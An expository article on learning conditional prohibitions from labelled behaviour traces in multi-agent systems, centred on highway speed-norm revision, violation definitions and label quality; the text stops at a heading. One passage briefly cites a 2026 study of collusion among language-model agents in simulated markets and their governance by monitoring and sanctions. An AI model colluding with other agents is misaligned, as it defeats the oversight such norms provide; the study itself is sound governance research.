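# Learning prohibitions from labelled behaviour traces in multi-agent systems

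## Norms, enforcement and objectives that cannot be forbidden directly

A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous agents that act in a shared environment. Road traffic is a common example, with cars, pedestrians and smart traffic lights as the agents. Designers often steer the agents with norms, which are standards of behaviour. An obligation is a norm that a state or course of action should occur, and a prohibition is a norm that it should not. Human designers usually write the norms, but as large logs of system behaviour have become available, researchers have also tried to learn norms from them. The methods start from traces, which are finite records of what agents did, each labelled as good or bad for the system as a whole. They try to learn a prohibition that the bad traces violate and the good ones do not.

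Traffic illustrates why a designer might learn a prohibition indirectly. The designer wants vehicles not to collide, but no driver can guarantee this, since another car may run into one that is standing at a red light. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) concludes that a designer cannot state a prohibition of collisions as a norm at all, because "not colliding" is not under an agent's direct control. A companion article, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022), adds that collisions also depend on the other agents and on the weather. Drivers do control their speed. If every collision in the logs happened when someone was driving fast, then "do not drive faster than 100 km/h" is a candidate norm, and one that each driver can obey alone.

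In an example from the complexity paper, heavy vehicles sometimes crash into a barrier at the bottom of a steep street with a blind corner. The system objective (what the whole system is meant to achieve) is that these crashes stop. The designer's vocabulary contains no word for a crash, only three basic facts: the vehicle is on that stretch of street, it is a large goods vehicle, and its speed exceeds 15 mph. In the five sample traces, all three facts hold together at some point in both bad traces but never in the three good ones. A rule that forbids large goods vehicles from exceeding 15 mph on that stretch therefore sorts the traces correctly without mentioning the barrier.

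Objectives and norms are therefore expressed in two different languages, and the designer has no translation between them. The highway experiment in the companion article has the same structure. Its norms can refer to a vehicle's position, speed and type, and in some runs to its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its objective combines emissions with travel time. A ten-kilometre journey is good if the vehicle's CO2 output never reaches 100 grams per second and the trip takes less than 450 seconds. A speed limit can only approximate this objective, because emissions depend on acceleration as well as speed. The problem is milder than with collisions, because emissions belong to a single vehicle's journey and a rule could conceivably cap them directly, but the experiment's norm language has no term for them.

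Dell'Anna and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier work by Corapi and others in inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples and background knowledge. In that work, the norms and the desired outcomes are expressed in the same language, so a designer can enforce the outcomes directly.

### Open systems and black-box agents

The gap would matter less if the designer also built the agents, because she could then choose agents and norms together and work out in advance how the agents would behave. In many systems she cannot do this, because agents built by other people may join. Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, characterise such open systems as ones where the members' internal architecture is not public, the members are self-interested and need not share a notion of global utility, and their interactions can always have unanticipated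 results. Their examples include electronic markets and peer-to-peer networks.

The highway study treats every vehicle as a black-box agent. The norm designer can observe a vehicle's position and speed but knows nothing about its goals or inner workings, so she cannot fully predict how it will react to a new speed limit. This makes it impossible, or at least computationally infeasible, to design norms that guarantee the objective for every possible mixture of agents.

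A norm that works today may stop working. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, imagine a narrowed road with cars arriving from both directions. When two cars face each other, the norm gives priority to the car from one particular side, and the other car must wait or is fined €10,000. The objective is to keep both queues below some threshold. The norm works well in light traffic, but when traffic grows heavy on the favoured side, the queue at the other end becomes too long even though everyone obeys the norm. Objectives can also change, as when a city starts to care about noise instead of delay. For both reasons, these researchers are at least as interested in norm revision, which means changing a norm already in force, as in writing new norms.

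### Regimentation and sanctions

Stating a norm does not by itself make agents comply, so the designer must ensure that they do. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this task as a problem in its own right in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. There are two basic methods. Regimentation makes violation impossible. In a graph of the system's states, where each path is a possible course of events, regimentation removes the paths on which an agent breaks the norm. For example, a speed limiter in every engine would regiment a speed limit. A sanction leaves those paths open but attaches a penalty to them, typically a fine, so an agent can still violate the norm but has fewer resources afterwards.

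Regimentation is sometimes the safer choice, but it requires someone who can program the agent or build a physical barrier, and in an open system the designer often can do neither. *Governing Governance*, a 2017 dissertation on the design of institutions for agents, adds that some circumstances justify a violation. It gives the example of a driver who may need to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. A regimented limit would prevent her from doing so.

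Dell'Anna and colleagues grant that regimentation can secure the objective "if the norms are aligned with the objectives", a condition that matters more when the norms are learned. The 2018 paper has an example in which they are not aligned. A road is 10 km long, the speed limit is 15 km/h, and the objective is that no car stays on the road for more than 35 minutes. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so regimentation would make every car miss the objective. The paper considers several repairs. The designer can raise the limit to 20 km/h, which cuts the trip to 30 minutes, or apply the old limit only when traffic is heavy. Because obeying the limit defeats the objective, she can also leave the limit alone and cut the fine from €10,000 to €5, so that more drivers ignore it.

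Sanctions require someone to detect violations, and some agents will break the norm and accept the penalty. In the highway simulation, 75% of the vehicles always comply with the norm in force, while the other 25% ignore it and drive as fast as they can. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest reading the second group as agents who can afford the sanction. These vehicles do not always violate the norm, since a truck in the simulation cannot exceed 130 km/h and traffic jams slow everybody. However, the split is a fixed input and the simulated drivers do not weigh a fine against the time saved, so a designer cannot use the experiment to work out how large a fine she needs.

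Designers of systems built on large language models now face the same choice. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between such agents in simulated markets, distinguishes regimentation, enforcement by monitoring and sanctions, and "meta-governance", the revision of norms after system-level failures. Learning prohibitions from traces is one way to make such revisions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents help enforce the norms themselves. Their instructions invite them to report others who violate norms and warn that a report may lead to a ban. A ban punishes a past violation but also makes further violations by that agent impossible, so the line between regimentation and enforcement by sanctions is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

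### From traces to norms and back

Any scheme of sanctions needs a record of behaviour. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) illustrates this with building regulations. Automated code checking examines a design document once, before construction, whereas agents that make decisions every day need continuous checks on their behaviour. The highway study uses such records to improve the norms themselves. Its method, Data-Driven Norm Revision (DDNR), is part of a loop with four functions.

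The first is monitoring, in which sensors follow each vehicle along the highway and store its journey as a trace of ten states, one per kilometre. Each state records the vehicle's position, its highest speed in that kilometre, whether it is a car or a truck, and how close it came to the vehicle ahead. The study assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes.

An evaluator, which may be a person or a program, then labels each trace as positive or negative for the system objective. Dell'Anna and colleagues make no assumption about how the evaluator decides, and they treat its labels as ground truth.

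This evaluator is different from a judge of violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* contains such a judge, a language model that receives the norms and an agent's recent actions and returns 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. Its instructions limit it to the actions and the stated norms. The evaluator in the highway loop ignores the norms and assesses only whether the journey was good for the system. A trace therefore gets two independent verdicts, which can disagree. In the highway experiment, which began from randomly chosen speed limits, on average 44% of the traces complied with the limit in force but were ones the evaluator labelled bad.

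To reduce these disagreements, the learner takes the labelled traces and the current norms and produces revised norms that should forbid more of the bad traces and fewer of the good ones. It is not given the objective. In the experiment, its data included the label for each journey but no information that emissions or travel time mattered. In principle, the same code could serve an objective about noise or accidents if someone can supply the labels.

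The last step is enforcement. The component that monitors the vehicles also announces the revised norms and sanctions to them, so that a vehicle entering the highway knows the rules and can decide whether to follow them. The monitor then records new traces of how the vehicles respond, and the cycle can begin again.

A weakness of the circular arrangement, discussed in the highway study, is that the learner only has data on how agents behave under the norms already in force. Suppose the speed limit is so low that all vehicles crawl and a jam forms. Every trace complies with the norm but is most likely bad. From such traces the learner can only propose stricter norms, when the designer probably needs a looser one. Dell'Anna and colleagues recommend collecting data under different norms, and possibly under none. This is sensible in a simulator, but on a real road the designer would have to suspend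 a rule to see what happens, which may be hard to justify when the objective is to avoid collisions.

None of these studies runs the loop of enforcement, monitoring and revision continuously. The 2018 paper sketches an early version without experiments. The highway study applies the learner to data it has already collected and leaves the repeated cycle to future work.

This way of making rules differs from both designing them in advance and learning ones that already exist. Design-time methods, such as the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz studied in the 1990s, derive constraints before the system runs. They need a formal model of what the agents can do, which makes it possible to prove that a rule works, but nobody has such a model for an open system full of black-box agents. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) argues that agents who join open systems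 cannot realistically know the norms beforehand and should learn them, for instance from being told off. Such newcomers can be right or wrong about the rules in force, whereas the learner in the highway loop already knows the rules and has the job of changing them for a central authority outside the group of agents.

### Separation and effect

One test of the approach is whether, for a given set of traces, there is a prohibition that every bad trace violates and no good trace does, and whether an algorithm can find it in reasonable time. This depends on the traces and on the language of the norms. For example, if good and bad journeys differ only in acceleration, but the language can express only speed and position, the search may fail however long it runs.

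A norm that perfectly separates past traces may still fail to bring about the objective when it is enforced. It may prohibit something that merely accompanies the harm, and the learner has no causal information with which to rule this out. Agents also change their behaviour once the norm applies to them. In some of the highway simulations, where travel time was half of the objective, vehicles obeying a very strict limit slowed down so much that they caused jams and delayed everyone behind them, including drivers who had no intention of obeying. The study measures how well its revised norms classify recorded journeys, but it does not enforce a revised norm and check whether emissions and travel times improve.

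## What a conditional prohibition forbids

Whether a prohibition separates good traces from bad ones depends on which traces violate it. Dell'Anna and colleagues define violation formally in both their complexity paper and their highway study. The two definitions differ in one detail, so some ordinary car journeys violate a prohibition under one definition but not the other.

### The parts of the rule

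A designer starts with a finite list of basic facts, such as "the vehicle is a truck". A state is the set of these facts that are true at one step, and a trace is a finite sequence of states. The designer can combine facts with "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). In the complexity paper, the designer can also use "not" (¬).

A conditional prohibition is a triple of such combinations, (condition, target, deadline). The condition switches the rule on, the target is what the rule forbids, and the deadline switches the rule off. In the highway study's example, a car that enters the second kilometre must not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. The triple is (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7), where sp70 means that the speed exceeds 70 km/h. Once the condition has held, the rule stays in force until the deadline holds, even if the condition becomes false again.

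A formula can describe any single state completely because the language includes "not", and "or" can join such descriptions into a formula for any set of states. Choosing a prohibition therefore means choosing three sets of states: those that switch the rule on, those it forbids and those that switch it off.

### The violation test

Number the states of a trace from 1 to m. According to the complexity paper, the trace violates the prohibition if there are positions i and j, with i ≤ j, such that:

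- the condition is true at i,
- the target is true at j, and
- there is no position k with i < k < j at which the deadline is true.

The positions i and j can be the same, so a single state can violate the rule. Traces with no such pair comply, including every trace on which the condition never holds.

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) gives an algorithm that reads the trace once, instead of trying every pair of positions, and stores only whether the rule is currently in force. At each state, the program switches the rule on if the condition holds. If the rule is on, the target holds and the deadline does not, the program reports a violation. Otherwise, if the deadline holds, it switches the rule off and moves on. The running time grows linearly with the length of the trace, and memory use stays constant.

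The test can also be a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states that adds operators such as "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. In the style of Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, a violation is

F(condition ∧ (¬deadline U (target ∧ ¬deadline))).

The formula is true when the condition holds at some point and the deadline stays false from then through a state where the target holds. This formula and the one-pass algorithm both check for a deadline at i or j itself, but the three-part test above does not.

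### The truck example

In the example of trucks on the steep street, p stands for "on the steep stretch", q for "large goods vehicle" and r for "faster than 15 mph". The prohibition in the complexity paper is (p ∧ q, p ∧ q ∧ r, ¬p). It comes into force when a truck is on the stretch, forbids the truck from exceeding 15 mph, and ends when the truck is off it. The table shows how the prohibition applies to the five sample traces, listing only the facts that are true in each state.

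| Trace | Label | States in order | Condition true at | Target true at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | {p, q}, {p, q}, {q} | 1, 2 | never | complies |
| 2 | good | { }, {p, r}, {p, r} | never | never | complies |
| 3 | good | {q, r}, {q, r} | never | never | complies |
| 4 | bad | {p, q}, {p, q, r}, {q} | 1, 2 | 2 | violates |
| 5 | bad | {p, q}, {p, q, r} | 1, 2 | 2 | violates |

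In trace 1, a truck drives slowly on the stretch. In trace 2, a lighter vehicle speeds on the stretch, and in trace 3, a truck speeds somewhere else. Because traces 2 and 3 are good, the rule cannot just forbid speeds over 15 mph. It has to specify both the place and the type of vehicle. In traces 4 and 5, the positions i = 1 and j = 2 establish the violation, because there is no state between them in which the deadline could occur.

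The paper gives two other prohibitions that sort the traces equally well. Since a truck remains a truck while it drives down the street, the designer can shorten the target, which gives (p ∧ q, r, ¬p). The designer can also write (⊤, p ∧ q ∧ r, ⊥), where ⊤ is true in every state and ⊥ in none. This rule is always in force and forbids the state in which all three facts hold.

The always-active rule agrees with the original one on every possible trace. Any state that satisfies the target p ∧ q ∧ r also satisfies the condition p ∧ q, so it is a violation by itself and the deadline makes no difference. The rule with the shortened target can disagree with the original. Suppose a truck drives slowly down the stretch and speeds up as soon as it has left, producing the trace {p, q}, {q, r}. The condition holds at the first state and the target r holds at the next, so by the definition above the truck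 has violated this rule, although it never drove fast on the steep street. None of the five traces contains this behaviour, so these traces are no basis for choosing between the rules.

### Two definitions of the deadline

The highway study defines violation in almost the same way, but it requires the deadline to be false at every k with i ≤ k ≤ j, so a deadline that is true at i or j also prevents a violation. Under this inclusive version, the truck that speeds up after leaving the stretch complies, because ¬p is already true when it speeds up. The truck does not comply under the strict version, which checks only the states strictly between i and j. Every violation under the inclusive version is also one under the strict version, but not the other way round.

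The difference is larger for the highway rule (km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7), because a position fact, once true, stays true for the rest of the journey. In the highway language, km2 means that the vehicle has reached the second kilometre, so a car in the eighth kilometre is in a state where km1 to km8 are all true.

Suppose a car stays at 60 km/h through the seventh kilometre and does 90 km/h in the eighth. Under the strict version, the car violates the rule with i = j = 8. The condition is true at 8, because km2 still holds and the vehicle is a car, and the target is also true there. No position lies strictly between 8 and 8, so the deadline cannot prevent the violation. Under the inclusive version, the car complies, because the deadline km7 is true at position 8, which is in the range for every choice of i.

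Under the strict version, the deadline has no effect on this rule, because every state of a car's journey from the second kilometre on satisfies the condition again. The speed limit therefore lasts to the end of the highway. Under the inclusive version, it covers kilometres 2 to 6, as the English sentence says. If each position fact were true only in its own kilometre, the two versions would differ only in the seventh kilometre, where the strict one would still forbid speeding.

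Dell'Anna and colleagues probably intended the inclusive version throughout. In the complexity paper's verbal explanation and diagram of its definition, the deadline is still false at both ends, and the older algorithm by Alechina and colleagues works the same way. However, the strict inequalities are not an isolated misprint, because they also appear in an earlier preprint, *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021), and both texts repeat them when they restate the learning problem in terms of sets of states.

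The choice matters little for the theory, because each version can express every rule of the other if the language contains "not". Adding "and the deadline is false" to both the condition and the target makes the strict test behave like the inclusive version. The inclusive version behaves like the strict test if the deadline is narrowed to exclude states where the condition or the target holds. Under the strict test, such states never save an agent from a violation anyway, because a state that satisfies the condition immediately reactivates the rule, and a forbidden state that occurs while the rule is in force is already a violation. The hardness of finding a perfectly fitting prohibition therefore does not depend on the definition used.

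The highway language has no "not", so the designer cannot make these changes there. Every fact true of a car doing 90 km/h in kilometre 3 is also true of one doing 90 km/h in kilometre 8, so without "not", a strict rule that forbids the first must also forbid the second. The learner and the monitor must also use the same version. A monitor that applied the strict test to the highway rule would fine drivers in kilometre 8 for breaking a limit they had been told ended at kilometre 7.

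### What the form cannot express

Both papers point out that a trace either violates a norm or does not, however many violations it contains. A conditional prohibition takes no account of how far a car exceeds the speed limit or for how long, so a car that briefly reaches 71 km/h in the third kilometre is classified the same way as one that drives at 140 km/h from the second kilometre to the sixth.

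A designer can recover some gradation by writing several prohibitions. In the definition Alechina and colleagues use, each norm carries its own sanction, so the designer could attach a small fine to 70 km/h and larger ones to 90 and 110. A designer can also count sanctions outside the norm. The logic in *Reasoning about Normative Update* can express, for example, that in some course of events an agent reaches its goal while incurring a particular sanction at most twice. More recently, the method in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) accounts for several violations over a period when punishing a learning agent.

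No single prohibition can allow a first offence and forbid a second. Suppose an agent alternates between a normal state n and an offending state s. If a rule forbids the trace (n, s, n, s, n), some state meets the condition and the same or a later state meets the target. If the two are the same kind of state, one occurrence is already a violation. If they are different, they appear next to each other in the same order in the shorter trace (n, s, n), so no deadline can fall between them. In both cases, the rule also forbids the trace with only one offence.

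The complexity paper gives a still simpler pair of traces that no conditional norm can tell apart. The good trace is (s1, s2, s3) and the bad trace is (s1, s1, s2, s3), which differs only in that the first state occurs twice. Suppose a prohibition is violated on the bad trace. There are three possibilities:

- The condition and the target both hold in s1. The good trace also contains s1, so it violates the rule too.
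- The condition holds in s1 and the target in s2 or s3. The good trace has the same states in the same order, with no additional state at which the deadline could occur.
- The condition and the target both hold within the part s2, s3, which is identical in the two traces.

In each case, the prohibition also forbids the good trace, under either definition of the deadline. A larger set of norms does not help, since each norm in it forbids both traces or neither.

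Alechina and colleagues use the same idea to prove that conditional norms are strictly less expressive than full temporal logic. Duplicating states in a trace never removes a violation of a conditional norm, but it can change the truth value of a temporal-logic formula, for instance one that refers to the next state. They accept the lower expressiveness because conditional norms are easy to understand, have very simple checking algorithms and are easier to approximate when a monitor can observe only some of the facts.

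How much the loss matters depends on how the monitor records behaviour. On the highway, each kilometre makes a new position fact true, so two successive states are never the same. But in a log with one reading per minute, a vehicle that stands still for ten minutes may produce the same state ten times. No conditional prohibition over that log can forbid a vehicle to stand for more than five minutes. The designer can add a fact such as "has been standing for five minutes", but only if she already suspects that duration matters, and the learner's output cannot indicate that it does.

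### Patterns over time and single actions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in the collection *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, classify norms by what they regulate. A state-based norm forbids a situation regardless of how it came about, such as more than eight people in a lift. An action-based norm forbids a step from one state to another, such as more than three schoolchildren entering a shop together. Conditional prohibitions are behaviour-based, so a violation can depend on the path an agent took to its present state.

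A temporary sign starts a 50 km/h limit, and further along the road two cars are driving side by side at 60 km/h. One passed the sign, and the other joined from a side street after it. If the monitor records the sign only at the moment a car passes it, the two cars are now in identical states and taking the same action. A prohibition conditional on passing the sign applies only to the first car. A rule that forbids an action in the current state must apply to both cars or neither, unless the designer adds "has passed the sign" to every later state.

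The highway vocabulary does this with its position facts. Under the inclusive version, the highway rule is equivalent to forbidding the states in which a car has reached kilometre 2, has not reached kilometre 7 and is going faster than 70 km/h. The truck rule is also equivalent to forbidding one state. The main examples in the two papers therefore make no real use of the rule's memory, although that memory distinguishes conditional prohibitions from the rules of many earlier norm-synthesis methods, which forbid actions in given states.

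A norm about actions can also depend on what an agent has already done. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (2017) uses norms in which the condition and the target are both actions. Once an agent has performed the first action, it must refrain from the second until a deadline.

### The conditional obligation

A conditional obligation, the counterpart of the prohibition, requires an agent to bring about a state before a deadline. A trace violates it if the condition is true at some position i, the deadline is true at some position j with i ≤ j, and the required state does not occur at any position from i to j inclusive. The definition printed in the complexity paper has the deadline true at the last state of the trace, but the later restatement has it true at j, which agrees with the paper's explanation.

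The same rule can sometimes be written as either a prohibition or an obligation. Alechina and colleagues consider a ringway where a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 and must not exceed 60 mph between them. The only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80 mph. As a prohibition, the rule comes into force at position 1 and forbids passing position 2 at 70 or 80 mph. As an obligation, it requires the car to pass position 2 at 60 mph before reaching position 3. The same journeys violate both, but a car that passes position 2 at 70 mph violates the prohibition immediately and the obligation only when it reaches position 3.

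Under the inclusive version, any obligation can be rewritten as a prohibition by exchanging the target and the deadline. "Once the condition holds, do X before Y" has the same violations as "once the condition holds, do not let Y happen until X has happened". The highway study considers only prohibitions, but in principle these can express every obligation, provided that the same facts may appear in the condition, the target and the deadline.

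An obligation whose deadline never arrives cannot be violated, which causes a problem with finite traces. In another example from the complexity paper, a certain kind of customer must receive a particular greeting before passing the greeter. One bad trace has a single state, in which the customer has neither received the greeting nor passed the greeter. The paper proposes an obligation to rule this trace out, but the trace complies under the paper's formal definition because the deadline has not occurred. The example works only if the end of a recording counts as a missed deadline, but then an agent could be in violation just because the monitor stopped recording too early.

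## Where the labels come from and what they mean

In their highway study, Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that an evaluator can label every trace good or bad. These labels are the learner's only information about the objective, so errors in the labels can cause errors in the norm.

### Labels for single journeys

The assumption is reasonable when one agent's record is enough to determine the label. Dell'Anna and colleagues mention a vehicle's own emissions or travel time, and a single run of a process, which an evaluator can compare with a model of how the process should go. On their highway, the CO2 cap and the 450-second time limit determine the label. To meet the time limit, a vehicle must average more than 80 km/h.

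A driver does not fully control the label. A vehicle that obeys a limit of 70 km/h along the whole highway needs at least 514 seconds, so its trip is labelled bad however careful the driver is. A faster driver stuck behind it may get a bad label too. The label describes the outcome of the trip, which may be due to the norm in force or somebody else's driving.

The trace also leaves out some of what the evaluator measures, because each state contains only the highest speed in that kilometre. Suppose two cars both reach 90 km/h in every kilometre, keep the same minimum distance and stay under the CO2 cap. One holds 90 km/h throughout and arrives after 400 seconds, while the other averages 75 km/h and takes 480. Their traces are identical but their labels are opposite, so any norm misclassifies one of them. Adding average speeds to the trace would distinguish them.

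Binary labels also lose information, since a trip of 451 seconds gets the same label as a trip of an hour. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that traces can serve an objective to different degrees. To use these degrees, a designer would also have to score how badly a trace violates a norm and would need a measure of fit that works for scores.

### Labels for a whole road

An evaluator cannot tell from one vehicle's trace whether there was a traffic jam, because a jam is a property of the road. Some objectives also depend on information that arrives much less often than traces, such as user feedback collected every few weeks or months. For such cases, Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest labelling traces in groups. If throughput was too low during some period, every trace from that period gets a negative label.

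The table shows an invented log of 200 journeys, half in free-flowing traffic and half in a jam. Each row stands for one trace that occurs many times.

| Behaviour in the trace | Free period (good) | Jam (bad) | Fewest possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a steady 90 km/h | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Truck at a steady 80 km/h | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Car at 130 km/h, close to the vehicle ahead | 0 | 5 | 0 |
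| Car crawling below 20 km/h | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Twenty vehicles in the jammed period passed before the queue formed and drove exactly like vehicles in the free period. A norm depends only on the trace, so it forbids all 70 of the steady cars or none of them. Allowing them produces 10 errors and forbidding them produces 60. In general, if a trace t occurs g(t) times with a good label and b(t) times with a bad one, every norm makes at least min(g(t), b(t)) errors on it. With N journeys in total, the accuracy of any norm is therefore at most

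1 − (1/N) · Σ min(g(t), b(t)),

where the sum runs over the different traces. Here the ceiling is 180 out of 200, or 90%. No norm fits this log perfectly, and neither a richer way of combining the recorded facts nor a better algorithm would help.

The norms that come close to the ceiling are also worrying. A ban on crawling classifies 175 journeys correctly, while a ban on fast, close driving classifies only 105 correctly. Yet the five fast drivers may have caused the jam, and the 75 crawling drivers were merely stuck in it and could not have obeyed a ban on crawling. The highway vocabulary happens to be unable to express a ban on crawling, because its speed facts all have the form "faster than x" and it lacks "not". With a larger vocabulary, the designer would have to spot the mistake.

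She could instead treat each period as a unit and look for a norm that at least one trace violates in every bad period and none violates in any good period. This is a multiple-instance learning problem. The twenty ordinary vehicles would then cause no conflict, since the norm may allow them as long as it forbids another trace from the jam. But the ban on crawling passes this test too. And if the jam arose only because too many people were driving normally at once, there may be no suitable trace to forbid. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave group labels to future work.

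### A behaviour that is bad one time in ten

The formal definition in the highway study splits a set of traces into a positive and a negative part, so no trace can belong to both. In their discussion of limitations, Dell'Anna and colleagues relax this and count repeated observations separately. They imagine a log with ten instances of the same truck journey. The evaluator labels one of them negative because it took place during a traffic jam, and the other nine positive because there was no jam.

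A norm that allows this journey agrees with nine of the ten verdicts, so a learner that selects norms by accuracy will tend to allow the journey, and a few stray labels will not mislead it. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect the part of their method that generates candidate norms to work on inconsistent data without modification, because it does not use the labels, but they have not tested this. Some methods for learning temporal-logic formulas also tolerate a share of wrong labels.

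Dell'Anna and colleagues read the one bad case in ten as a sign that the truck's behaviour is not highly correlated with jams. Whether that is right depends on how often jams occur otherwise. If only one in a hundred other journeys coincides with a jam, this behaviour coincides with jams ten times as often, and the designer may well want to forbid it. Allowing it would still be more accurate, because nothing went wrong on most occasions.

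This matters more when the objective is to avoid collisions, since even very dangerous driving usually ends safely. Most drunk drivers, for example, get home without a crash. If the labels record only whether there was a crash, a ban on drunk driving forbids many "good" journeys for each bad one, and a learner that counts errors would reject the ban.

### Two agents and one collision

A shared outcome also makes it hard to assign credit or blame. Suppose a log contains 1,000 journeys and one collision. A deer runs onto the road, driver B brakes hard, and driver A, who is following closely, runs into the back of B's car. Nobody else braked hard that day, but 400 other drivers followed closely and arrived safely. The evaluator labels both A's and B's journeys bad and the other 998 good.

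A ban on hard braking gets 999 journeys right and misses only A. A ban on following closely gets A right but misses B and forbids 400 good journeys, so it is right on only 599. The learner will therefore ban hard braking. Forbidding a rare behaviour causes few errors, so in effect the blame falls on whoever behaved unusually. Sometimes that driver is at fault, but here the designer would much prefer a rule about following distance, which protects everyone when a deer appears.

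The evaluator could avoid this by labelling only A's journey bad. It might still be best to have no norm, since a ban on following closely would now forbid 400 good journeys and only one bad one. More importantly, the evaluator would have had to decide who was responsible, which is a large part of what the designer hoped to learn from the data.

A designer could also merge the two journeys into one trace whose states contain facts about both cars. The label then applies to the right object, and a learner can find the combination "B brakes hard while A is close behind". However, neither driver alone can obey a prohibition of this combination, and a prohibition of collisions was ruled out for the same reason.

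### Asking an expert about selected cases

Other researchers learn norms without a full set of labels, using expert answers, behaviour they presume to be compliant, or sanctions that agents receive. Most of these methods recover norms already in force rather than design norms to meet an objective, so a method can succeed at its task even when the norm it recovers is harmful.

The exception, in part, is a method for rules that lawyers find hard to write down, such as the boundary between tax planning and tax avoidance. Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023), in *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, give the example of the "Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich". This scheme was legal until 2015 and let companies move royalty payments to offshore tax havens without incurring Dutch withholding tax. The authorities could close such loopholes if they knew about them, but often only the users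 of a scheme know how it works. The proposed method searches for schemes and asks an expert about a few of them:

1. A simulated agent looks for the most profitable sequence of actions that the written rules allow.
2. A program varies this sequence slightly to produce similar ones.
3. An expert, such as a judge or a team of legal analysts, rules on a small number of the sequences. The program uses these rulings to estimate labels for similar sequences.
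4. The program searches for a formal description that covers as many non-compliant sequences and as few compliant ones as possible.
5. The description becomes an enforced rule, and the agent looks for the next profitable scheme.

In the fourth step, the program maximises the number of non-compliant sequences covered minus the number of compliant ones covered. Maximising accuracy would select the same rule, because the two scores differ only by a constant and a scaling factor. The paper illustrates the framework with a practical example and with a simulated agent that finds paths on a grid.

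The method needs few rulings because it assumes a lot about the agent. Fratrič and colleagues consider a single agent in a deterministic environment and assume that it maximises a utility function that the designer must specify. They also assume that experts rule consistently and that violations cluster into distinct schemes, each near a local peak of the agent's profit. The learned norm is valid only for a given starting point, such as an agent beginning with $1,000. A designer does not know the utility functions of black-box agents, so she could use the method only if she were willing to guess that they seek profit.

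This is still closer to norm design than the methods below are, because an expert can condemn behaviour that no written rule covers. But the expert judges whether a scheme complies with an unwritten legal standard, and nobody measures its effect on tax revenue or the economy.

### Behaviour presumed compliant

A learner may have no bad traces, only records of agents who presumably follow the rules. These records are consistent with many norms, from one that forbids nothing to one that forbids everything the agents have not yet done. Two methods narrow the possibilities with an assumption about what agents want. If an agent would benefit from an action but still avoids it, a norm probably forbids it.

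In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) apply this idea in a simulated orchard. Agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the nearby river. Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations, and a newcomer watches them for 300 steps. The newcomer considers 68 possible norms. For each one, it calculates how valuable every action would be to another agent if that norm were in force, and assumes that the agent is more likely to take more valuable actions. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of norms that make the observed actions more likely. For example, if an agent repeatedly leaves apples unpicked in other agents' territory, that is evidence for a property norm.

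The newcomer adopts a norm once it assigns that norm a probability of at least 0.95. By the end of the episode, it had adopted on average 83% of the norms in force (its recall), but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were in force (its precision). These averages imply that it adopted roughly thirteen norms, about four of them real. After 75 steps, precision had been 47% and recall 25%, so with more observation the newcomer found most of the real norms but added false ones even faster. When only one norm was in force, final precision was 6%.

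Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main reasons. The experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became very dirty. The newcomer sometimes concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, although that situation had simply never arisen. The newcomer also updated its belief in each norm separately, so if several overlapping norms explained the same behaviour, it could accept all of them when one would have been enough.

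The newcomer made the opposite mistake with an obligation that was hard to fulfil. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and the payment often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4.

These errors arise because the newcomer assumes that the other agents know the norms with certainty, mostly comply with them, and otherwise pursue interests it can model. In another experiment, three newcomers watched each other with no experienced agents present, and tentatively complied with norms that might exist. There were no existing norms to learn, but because each newcomer assumed the others were complying with some, they converged on shared norms, many of which served no function.

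*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) learns from expert demonstrations by inverse constrained reinforcement learning, in which a program alternates between improving its own behaviour and inferring constraints until it can reproduce what the experts do. Symplex first trains an agent to reach a goal. It then looks for an action that the agent currently rates best but that never appears in the demonstrations, and treats that action as forbidden. A rule learner generalises from such actions to a readable rule, the program changes the agent's reward to penalise breaking the rule, and the cycle repeats.

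The demonstrations all serve as positive traces, and the program generates the negative ones itself. This can go wrong when the experts had a choice. If two streets lead to the goal equally quickly and all the experts took the northern one, a learner that takes the southern one will label its own route a violation. A human user can reject the resulting rule or supply a counterexample.

Deane and Ray tested Symplex in SUMO, the traffic simulator that the highway study also uses. It learned two rules, to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. They then added demonstrations in which drivers left the road to avoid a pothole. Symplex learned to avoid the pothole and gave this rule a larger penalty than the rule about staying on the road, so the agent left the road to drive around the pothole. The case study shows that Symplex can learn such exceptions, but it reports neither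 error rates nor how many demonstrations the method needs.

Both methods use the existing community's behaviour as the standard. If the expert drivers on a congested road all follow each other too closely, Symplex has no basis for forbidding it. An outcome label could at least indicate that something is wrong with how everyone drives.

### Public sanctions

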